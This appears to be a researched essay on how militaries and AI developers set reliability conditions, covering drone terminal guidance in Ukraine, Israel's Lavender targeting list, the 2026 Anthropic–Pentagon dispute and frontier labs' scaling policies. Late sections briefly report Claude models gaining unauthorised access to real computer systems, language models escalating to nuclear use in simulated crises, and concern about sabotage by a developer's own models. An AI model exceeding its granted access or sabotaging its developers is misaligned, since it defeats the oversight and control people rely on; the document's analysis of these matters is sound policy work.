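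The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so choosing the wrong object doesn't seem to have caused the deaths either. Testing how well the software recognises propane tanks would not have revealed this danger. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and better software would not have answered the objection to that decision.

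Ukraine says that Russia had been testing these drones since May over Zaporizhzhia, a city full of civilians. Russia doesn't appear to have published any condition that such a drone must meet before use. As recently as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found only limited functions, such as terminal guidance and target locking, on both sides.

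### Did necessity replace a condition?

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes replacing Ukrainian soldiers with machines as "an existential necessity". Fedorov also defends robots and drones as a way to save soldiers' lives. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. On this view, Ukraine needed the machines so badly that nobody asked whether they had passed a test.

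A pilot still chose the target for nearly all the guided drones in the war. On target selection, this supports the usual argument that terminal guidance did not relax human control. Meduza reports that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. Guidance may even help pilots choose more carefully, because they can mark the target while the picture is clear instead of steering through static.

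But control also includes being able to stop an attack. Before terminal guidance, a drone that lost its link usually hit nothing important. This was a crude, accidental safeguard, since an attack that nobody could supervise would probably fail. With terminal guidance, the drone continues the attack after losing the link. Enemy jamming also affects when the pilot loses control, so the side under attack can remove the supervision that might have protected a passer-by.

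This loosens human control, but only modestly. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell either, and a drone that saw its target seconds ago is likely to be more accurate than a shell. Necessity is a good reason to accept the change, but it doesn't justify the army's failure to count attacks on wrong targets, since counting them wouldn't have delayed any purchases.

Necessity is a weaker argument for drones that search for their own targets. Terminal guidance already deals with jamming in the last stretch of the flight. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot can watch the target until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but with it, jamming doesn't always force an army to give up human control to hit a target. For long-range attacks on a refinery or an airfield, a person can choose the target before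 launch and leave only the navigation to the machine. The strongest case for letting a drone search is a mobile target far beyond radio range, such as an air-defence launcher, whose position nobody knows in advance.

It is also unclear how much the Ukrainian ban has restrained anyone. CSIS said autonomy had not reached the battlefield mainly because the technology was immature. Azhnyuk likewise thought one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were feasible but saw no prospect of "massive deployment". The strikes in Crimea suggest that the military either made an exception to the ban or understood it to allow experiments. Fedorov did not tell the New York Times what result would justify mass production.

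## Israel's Lavender system: a reported 90 percent accuracy test

In Ukraine, software has mostly taken over the last stretch of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target. Israeli intelligence officers say their army used software earlier in the process in Gaza, to suggest whom to kill. The system, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender could not fire weapons, and people still approved the strikes. But the army reportedly relaxed its checks after a sample of Lavender's names came out about 90% correct, letting officers approve a name in seconds without looking at the evidence behind it.

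Of the cases so far, Lavender comes closest to having met a numerical performance condition. Nobody seems to have published a maximum error rate that Phalanx or Patriot had to meet before crews could use automatic fire, and the Pentagon's directive doesn't set one. But the Israeli military denies much of the story about Lavender, and nobody outside the military seems to have seen the test sample.

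### What the officers described

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously reserved this kind of targeting for senior operatives and assessed each of them thoroughly.

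Ynetnews reports that early in the war the intelligence unit checked a random sample of names, concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate, and got approval to use it extensively. The sample reportedly contained several hundred names. From then on, the officers said, nobody had to find out why Lavender had marked someone or read the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that he usually spent about 20 seconds on a name, only to confirm that the target was male. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men so that the air force could bomb them when they were home with their families.

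A ship's crew has only seconds to decide because a missile is on its way. There is more time to decide whether to bomb a man asleep in his house, so the 20 seconds spent on each name must have been due to the number of names. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would have needed about 23 days. That would have been possible, though it would have slowed the bombing considerably.

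### The military's account

The Israeli military says that AI has never independently selected a target. It gave its fullest statement in October 2026, in response to *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists the statement's seven points. Two of them are that Lavender is a database that helps intelligence analysts and does not contain targets approved for attack, and that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, while operational commanders decide whether to strike. In 2024 the military also said that its rules require analysts to make "independent examinations" of each target, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

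A military official described the whole process for i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026):

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Staff from outside intelligence choose the weapon, the timing and the intended effect.
4. Legal advisers review the plan and can add conditions or send it back.
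5. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff look at fresh surveillance or intelligence, and can still cancel.
7. A different unit assesses the result.

The official said that the film's interviewees had worked only in the first stage and could not know what happened later. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) reports that the air force steered some missiles away after firing them because civilians had appeared nearby.

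But the official had not seen the full film, and at least one interviewee describes a later role. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that this officer gave clearance to bomb in hundreds of cases, knowing that families were at home. He is anonymous, so outsiders can't check his account either.

Both accounts could be largely true, since the military is describing what its rules require and the officers are describing what they did. The main question is whether, at the second stage, a separate officer examined the intelligence on every name. If so, a 20-second check elsewhere would matter much less, and the account of relaxed checking would be mostly wrong. If the 20-second check was the only verification, the later stages probably wouldn't catch its errors. A lawyer who reads that a house belongs to a Hamas fighter will consider whether bombing it is lawful, but may have no reason to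 ask whether the man is a fighter.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems. None of the seven points in the 2026 rebuttal concerns an accuracy test, so the rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that one took place.

### What 270 correct names out of 300 would show

Suppose the officers drew 300 names at random and found 270 of them correct. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because it is only for samples with no errors. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

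1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

The true share of correct names is then probably about 87% to 93%. Among 37,000 names, that means about 3,700 errors, with a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The exact sample size matters less than one might expect.

| Names checked | Correct | Likely range for all names | Errors among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 84–96% | 1,500 to 5,900 |
| 300 | 270 | 87–93% | 2,400 to 5,000 |
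| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% | 3,000 to 4,400 |

These people would be wrongly marked but not necessarily killed, since the army may not have attacked everyone on the list. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

The sample measured the share of marked people who really were militants, as far as the checkers could tell. An officer needs that share to decide whether to trust a name, just as Patriot's operators needed to know how many of the "missiles" on their screens were friendly aircraft.

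The sample did not include a comparison with human analysts. Working by hand under the same pressure, they might have been right 95% of the time, or 80%. If their accuracy was 80%, replacing them with Lavender would have reduced the share of wrong names, which is the best argument for what the army reportedly did. But the number of wrong names could still rise if Lavender produced more names overall. A slow process that is wrong 20% of the time and produces 1,000 names makes 200 errors, far fewer than Lavender's 3,700.

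### What the sample left out

The 90% figure depends on who counts as a militant. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. If the 300 names included 240 active fighters, 30 people with loose ties and 30 with no ties, a checker who counted loose ties as correct would get 90%, while a stricter checker would get 80%. The stricter rate would mean about 7,400 errors on the full list.

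The list's accuracy also depends on the cut-off score. Somebody has to decide how high a rating puts a person on the list, and lowering the cut-off adds people about whom the evidence is weaker. If 90% of the 20,000 highest-rated people were correctly identified, but only 70% of the next 17,000 were, the combined list would contain 7,100 errors and be 81% correct. A sample drawn before the army lowered the cut-off would not show this drop. The cut-off that applied when the officers took their sample does not seem to be public.

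The checkers also could not question the people on the list. They presumably compared Lavender's answer with the army's files, and if a file linked a phone to the wrong man, Lavender and the checker could easily make the same mistake. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Correctly identifying a man did not ensure that he was home when the bomb hit. According to a summary of Abraham's investigation by the news site IMEMC, officers did not always verify in real time that the target was there, and some strikes hit homes when he was elsewhere. Automated software also miscounted the civilians in each household.

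Suppose the air force bombs the homes of 1,000 people Lavender marked as militants, and 900 of them are militants. These figures and the ones that follow are invented but not outlandish. If 80% of the marked people are at home, four other people are in each home, and each bomb kills everyone inside, the strikes kill 720 militants and 4,080 others. Militants are then 15% of the dead, even though the list was 90% accurate.

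The number of civilian deaths the army was prepared to accept is bitterly disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats +972's report that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The military denies that its directives ever automatically authorised a fixed number. The official who spoke to i24NEWS thought an interviewee had confused permission with a threshold above which a more senior commander has to sign. Both sides therefore seem to accept that such numbers existed, but disagree about what they allowed. Either way, testing the accuracy of the names could not show whether the number of civilian deaths was acceptable.

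Later assessments have mostly concerned the law or the war as a whole. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Kurz, 2026) is an interview with two researchers about an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. A UN commission has called Israel's conduct in Gaza genocide, which Israel rejects. Neither assessment seems to include a new count of how many of Lavender's names were wrong.

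### Approval in name only

An approval is nominal if the person giving it lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. One of Abraham's sources called the officers' role a "rubber stamp". The officers were still in the loop, since no strike went ahead without a person's decision. The Pentagon's senior review would not have applied to a comparable American system, because Lavender is not a weapon.

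Ben Daniel argues that once people approve targets in seconds, one can learn very little from a signature about who is being killed or why. His essay is a fierce polemic against the war, but this point doesn't depend on his politics. If 200 of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the 20-second check would remove them but leave 3,500 wrongly marked men, raising the list's accuracy from 90% to about 90.5%.

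An army could test whether its officers' approvals are nominal by slipping 50 names it knows to be civilians into the queue, withholding them from the air force, and counting how many the officers approve. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding pictures of fake weapons to the X-ray images. If officers approved 48 of the 50, the check would be catching almost no errors. This count would be more informative than the time spent on each name, because an experienced analyst may spot some errors quickly and a tired one can stare at a file for ten minutes without taking it in.

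### Was 90% really a condition?

No one is reported to have set 90% as the pass mark before the officers took the sample. They may have found 90% and then decided it was good enough, and the army might also have accepted 80%. This is the biggest weakness in treating Lavender as a case where a machine met a condition. An order containing the 90% figure and dated before the sample would remove that weakness.

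The share of names that are correct is a better measure than most, because two people can calculate it if they first agree on what a militant is. But the intelligence unit reportedly ran the test itself, on a tool it wanted to use, and there is no sign that anyone from outside repeated it.

A bad test result probably could not have stopped the change. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. He was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews recalled constant pressure to supply more targets. The wish to spend less human time on each target predated the war. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit,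 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

The demand for targets gave the army a strong reason to shorten the checks whatever the sample showed. The test may still have mattered, since someone apparently thought it worth doing before granting approval, and a result of 50% might have been too embarrassing to ignore. On the public evidence, though, the demand for targets explains the change at least as well as the 90% result does.

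A commander could have restored control simply by ordering officers to read the files again, but it would have been harder to know when to do so without further measurement, and there is no report of a second sample. The military says that its assessments after strikes have led it to review hundreds of incidents, but it doesn't appear to have published an error rate from them. Checking 300 new names every week, at half an hour each, would have taken 150 hours a week, or about four analysts working full time, and would have shown fairly soon whether the list was getting worse.

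## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026: what counts as reliable enough

In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to relax a limit that kept the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, saying that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) was not yet reliable enough. It doesn't appear to have said what would be enough, so this case has no figure to examine like the 90% reported for Lavender. The Pentagon, which wanted no such limit, blacklisted the company. One court has since struck the blacklisting down, and another has upheld a version of it under a different law.

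### From contract to blacklist

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. It answers questions and can carry out tasks when connected to other software. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

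*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon didn't treat these terms as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

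In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a section of his AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

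Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued over the two limits by email from December to March. Michael called the limits "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei in person that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the department.

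He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a security risk and the second implied it was essential to national security.

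Anthropic refused in that statement, published on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, and wrote "I think we are very close here".

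### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law, from 2010, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military computer system. The second, from 2018, is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
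|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 | 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation and the two orders of 27 February | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April order undid the March injunction. That seems to be a mistake, because the two orders concerned different designations, and in August the California court still described its injunction as being in effect.

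In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who manipulates a product in a way that could deny its use. In the majority's view, Anthropic met that test because it shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

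The Pentagon was already replacing Claude. At the end of August it added Grok and ChatGPT to its AI portal, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. By 11 September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). As of 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would.

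Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, but its reliability came up at the appeals hearing in May. Two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI could justify the Pentagon's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had used much the same point to argue for keeping Claude out of weapons. Unpredictability is a weak reason for excluding Anthropic in particular, because the models replacing Claude are unpredictable too.

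### A standard without a number

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. This is a performance condition rather than an objection in principle, since a better model could meet it. A better model would not resolve his objection to mass surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

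Anthropic's statement doesn't specify a test, an error rate or who would judge the result, and neither does the California court's account of the emails. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A source close to the company said in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* that the models behave unpredictably in new situations, which in a weapon could cause "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation". These examples partly define failure, but while testers could count friendly fire fairly easily, they would have trouble agreeing on what counts as escalation.

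Anthropic also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept. That was a missed opportunity, because joint research would have needed a way to measure progress, and an independent tester was already available. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations. The evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and with model baselines.

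If the two sides had agreed on a limit of one wrong target in 1,000 decisions, testers would have needed about 3,000 trials without an error to show that a model met it. Anthropic trains a new model for each release rather than updating the old one, so the testing would have to start again each time. With a release every three months, testers would have to run about 33 trials a day. They could easily do that in a simulator, but probably not in live exercises.

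Even then, the test might miss the problem Anthropic was most worried about, unless many of the trials involved situations new to the model.

Anthropic's condition does well on the first of the five questions and badly on the rest. The company stated the condition before anyone was known to have put Claude in a weapon. But the condition can't be measured, and Anthropic seems to be the only judge of whether it has been met. Anthropic's judgment deserves some weight, because the company knows its models better than anyone and gave up revenue by refusing. The Pentagon could still fairly have asked what evidence would change Anthropic's mind. It could also have proposed its own numerical threshold, but there is no sign that it did.

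The condition also could not have stopped the Pentagon from relaxing control. The limit existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It could only decline to sell, and the Pentagon had three other suppliers.

### Oversight as a separate objection

Amodei makes a second argument in his statement that is easy to confuse with the first. He wrote that "without proper oversight", fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need don't yet exist.

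Greater accuracy would not fully address this concern. Soldiers ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd may refuse, but a drone could correctly identify everyone in the crowd and still hit them all. In a January essay, Amodei discussed autonomous weapons alongside surveillance and called for guardrails against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If the worry is that a government could use force without anyone's cooperation, a more reliable weapon increases the danger. The remedy would be rules about who may give the weapon orders, who can stop it and who sees the records afterwards. The February statement doesn't describe the missing guardrails, so the condition on guardrails is even harder to check than the one on reliability.

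Anthropic also left unclear which weapons it meant. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". Read literally, that excludes a swarm whose supervisor has two seconds to stop each attack, because a person is still on the loop. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", might cover it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official complained of a considerable grey area around both limits and called negotiating individual cases unworkable. The Pentagon was right that the limit on autonomous weapons had such a grey area.

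In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues criticise the same limits as too narrow. They note that Anthropic might still allow Claude to be part of targeting software that isn't itself a weapon. A system like Lavender would arguably comply as long as an officer approved each name, even if each approval took only 20 seconds.

### The case against a supplier's veto

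The Pentagon's main argument is that an elected government, bound by law, should decide how its armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

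If four companies each wrote their own definition of an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to know which model each piece of software used before giving an order.

In December, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports two versions of the answer. People familiar with the administration's view say Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack, while people familiar with Anthropic's view say the company offered to accommodate missile defence. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use.

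If Michael's account is right, the arrangement was bad, since a crew with a few minutes to respond can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But a written exception for missile defence, agreed in advance, would have solved that problem. Michael resisted separating defensive from offensive weapons, telling Amodei that "there is no distinction in our world" between them, though the Pentagon's own directive makes that distinction in its exemptions from senior review.

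According to SecurityWeek, Michael traced the dispute to a debate about using AI in Golden Dome. He said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Such procedures could be better than a supplier's blanket ban, particularly if they included error rates.

The Pentagon also argues, correctly, that existing rules already govern its weapons. But "any lawful use" refers to the law, and the Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on how reliable the department's AI models must be. The testing requirements come mainly from the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite and which Trump ordered it to rewrite in June. A contract containing Anthropic's limits would have been one of the few restrictions the Pentagon could not change by itself.

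None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of a weapon. The source who spoke to ARY News said Anthropic was not accusing the Pentagon of planning to do so. The two sides may have been disagreeing about a use that neither expected soon, which would help explain why nobody wrote a test for it.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he would seek a contract covering any use except those that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud, such as autonomous offensive weapons.

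The contract extracts that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred it from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive doesn't require a person to select each target, so the clause may exclude very little, and a looser directive could narrow it further without a change to the contract. OpenAI revised the terms a few days later, but the main addition was a more explicit limit on surveillance of Americans.

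Keeping the models in the cloud offers some protection, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a data centre. A cloud model therefore could not easily guide the drone through the last stretch of an attack. It could still choose the targets before launch, or assign them to a swarm whose links were working.

In a staff memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He soon apologised for the memo's tone in a statement published by Anthropic, where he also wrote that even OpenAI had later called its announcement confusing. His criticism was fair insofar as OpenAI's weapons clause depends on policy the Pentagon controls, but Anthropic's limit also depended on the customer complying with it.

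### What anyone has measured

Nobody seems to have published a trial of how often a frontier language model picks the wrong target under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's evaluations of Claude might include relevant evidence, but the results aren't public. Dorsey and colleagues argue that language models are known for erroneous output and may not be ready for anything as changeable as war. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't include an error rate, and a model that invents legal citations won't necessarily misidentify targets.

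There is more evidence on decisions about escalation. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. This somewhat supports Anthropic's worry about unintended escalation. But the models were playing heads of government, not checking whether a vehicle was hostile, and they may have treated the exercise as a game. No humans played the same scenarios, so it is also hard to say how much worse the models were than people.

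On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents outside military use in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents show that a model can take actions its developer did not intend, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks the models carried out.

As of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, and no later public report appears to have changed that. American forces reportedly did use Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, though its role is not public. Anthropic's condition therefore remains untested. The Pentagon changed suppliers without showing that any model had become reliable enough, and has not publicly said what a replacement would have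 to achieve before selecting targets.

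## AI developers' own conditions for giving models more freedom

Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons applied to a customer, but AI developers also set conditions for themselves. These cover whether to build or release a stronger model and how much a model may do without a person approving each step. Developers have written much more about building and releasing models than about letting them act alone.

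A weapon should get more freedom once it performs well enough, whereas strong performance in a new AI model is a warning sign. Developers test whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon. If it is, they should have stronger safeguards ready before they continue. Outsiders therefore need to check both whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

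### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

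Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares the 2023 policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

| | 2023 | Version 3, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before going on | The safeguards for the model's level | Approval by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, with a public account of the risks |
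| If safeguards fall short | Pause | Delay required only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Standard for safeguards | Lists of specific controls | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Regular checks | Tests every three months | A risk report every three to six months |
| Effect of competitors | Looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly | Central to whether Anthropic must delay |

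Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic added that the situation had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem it thought likely.

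The two remaining duties to delay apply to models that have crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither duty would apply if even one careless competitor were close behind, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic would still be free to pause, and in April it added a sentence to make that clear.

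### Revisions that came just before a test

The early policy was specific enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. In a review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse, and dropped the fixed margin, which it had no reliable way to measure.

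Those changes are defensible, and so are many of the later ones, though their timing is sometimes awkward. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level, so that it no longer had to protect a model's files against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the few employees able to steal a model added little to the main danger, which was misuse by large numbers of people. That may be right, but the timing would also fit a company that changed the rule because it could not meet it.

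On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic kept the requirement attached to the old threshold, to make a written case about the risk of sabotage by its own models, but moved it to another part of the policy.

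### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed a model's release only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version instead sorts models by capability. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

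The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. At least the announcement is easy to check.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a company body to approve a written safety case before general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. The company recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt them too. This clause is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't list steps the company would have to take before relaxing the safeguards.

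Before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, all three companies already had some way to loosen their rules because of competitors. The rewrite made competitors part of Anthropic's ordinary rule.

### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic worries about models doing AI research because a model that improves its successors could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. The company has often reworded its threshold for this capability.

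| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| February 2026 | AI that fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, but clearly about the models' capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
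| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

In the July version, Anthropic would also treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If they could not, Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It would also have to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and seem likely that continuing the trend would bring further acceleration.

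Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total. Fitting two such years of progress into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

This condition is much better defined than "reliable enough" because it gives a number, a baseline and a worked example. But it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

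### What METR found

Anthropic published its first judgment on the new threshold in its February risk report. The report's outside reviewer, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and framing, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

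The next risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the latest change to the threshold. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher true figure "plausible". METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

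"Less than 2" was accurate but did not show how close to 2 the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

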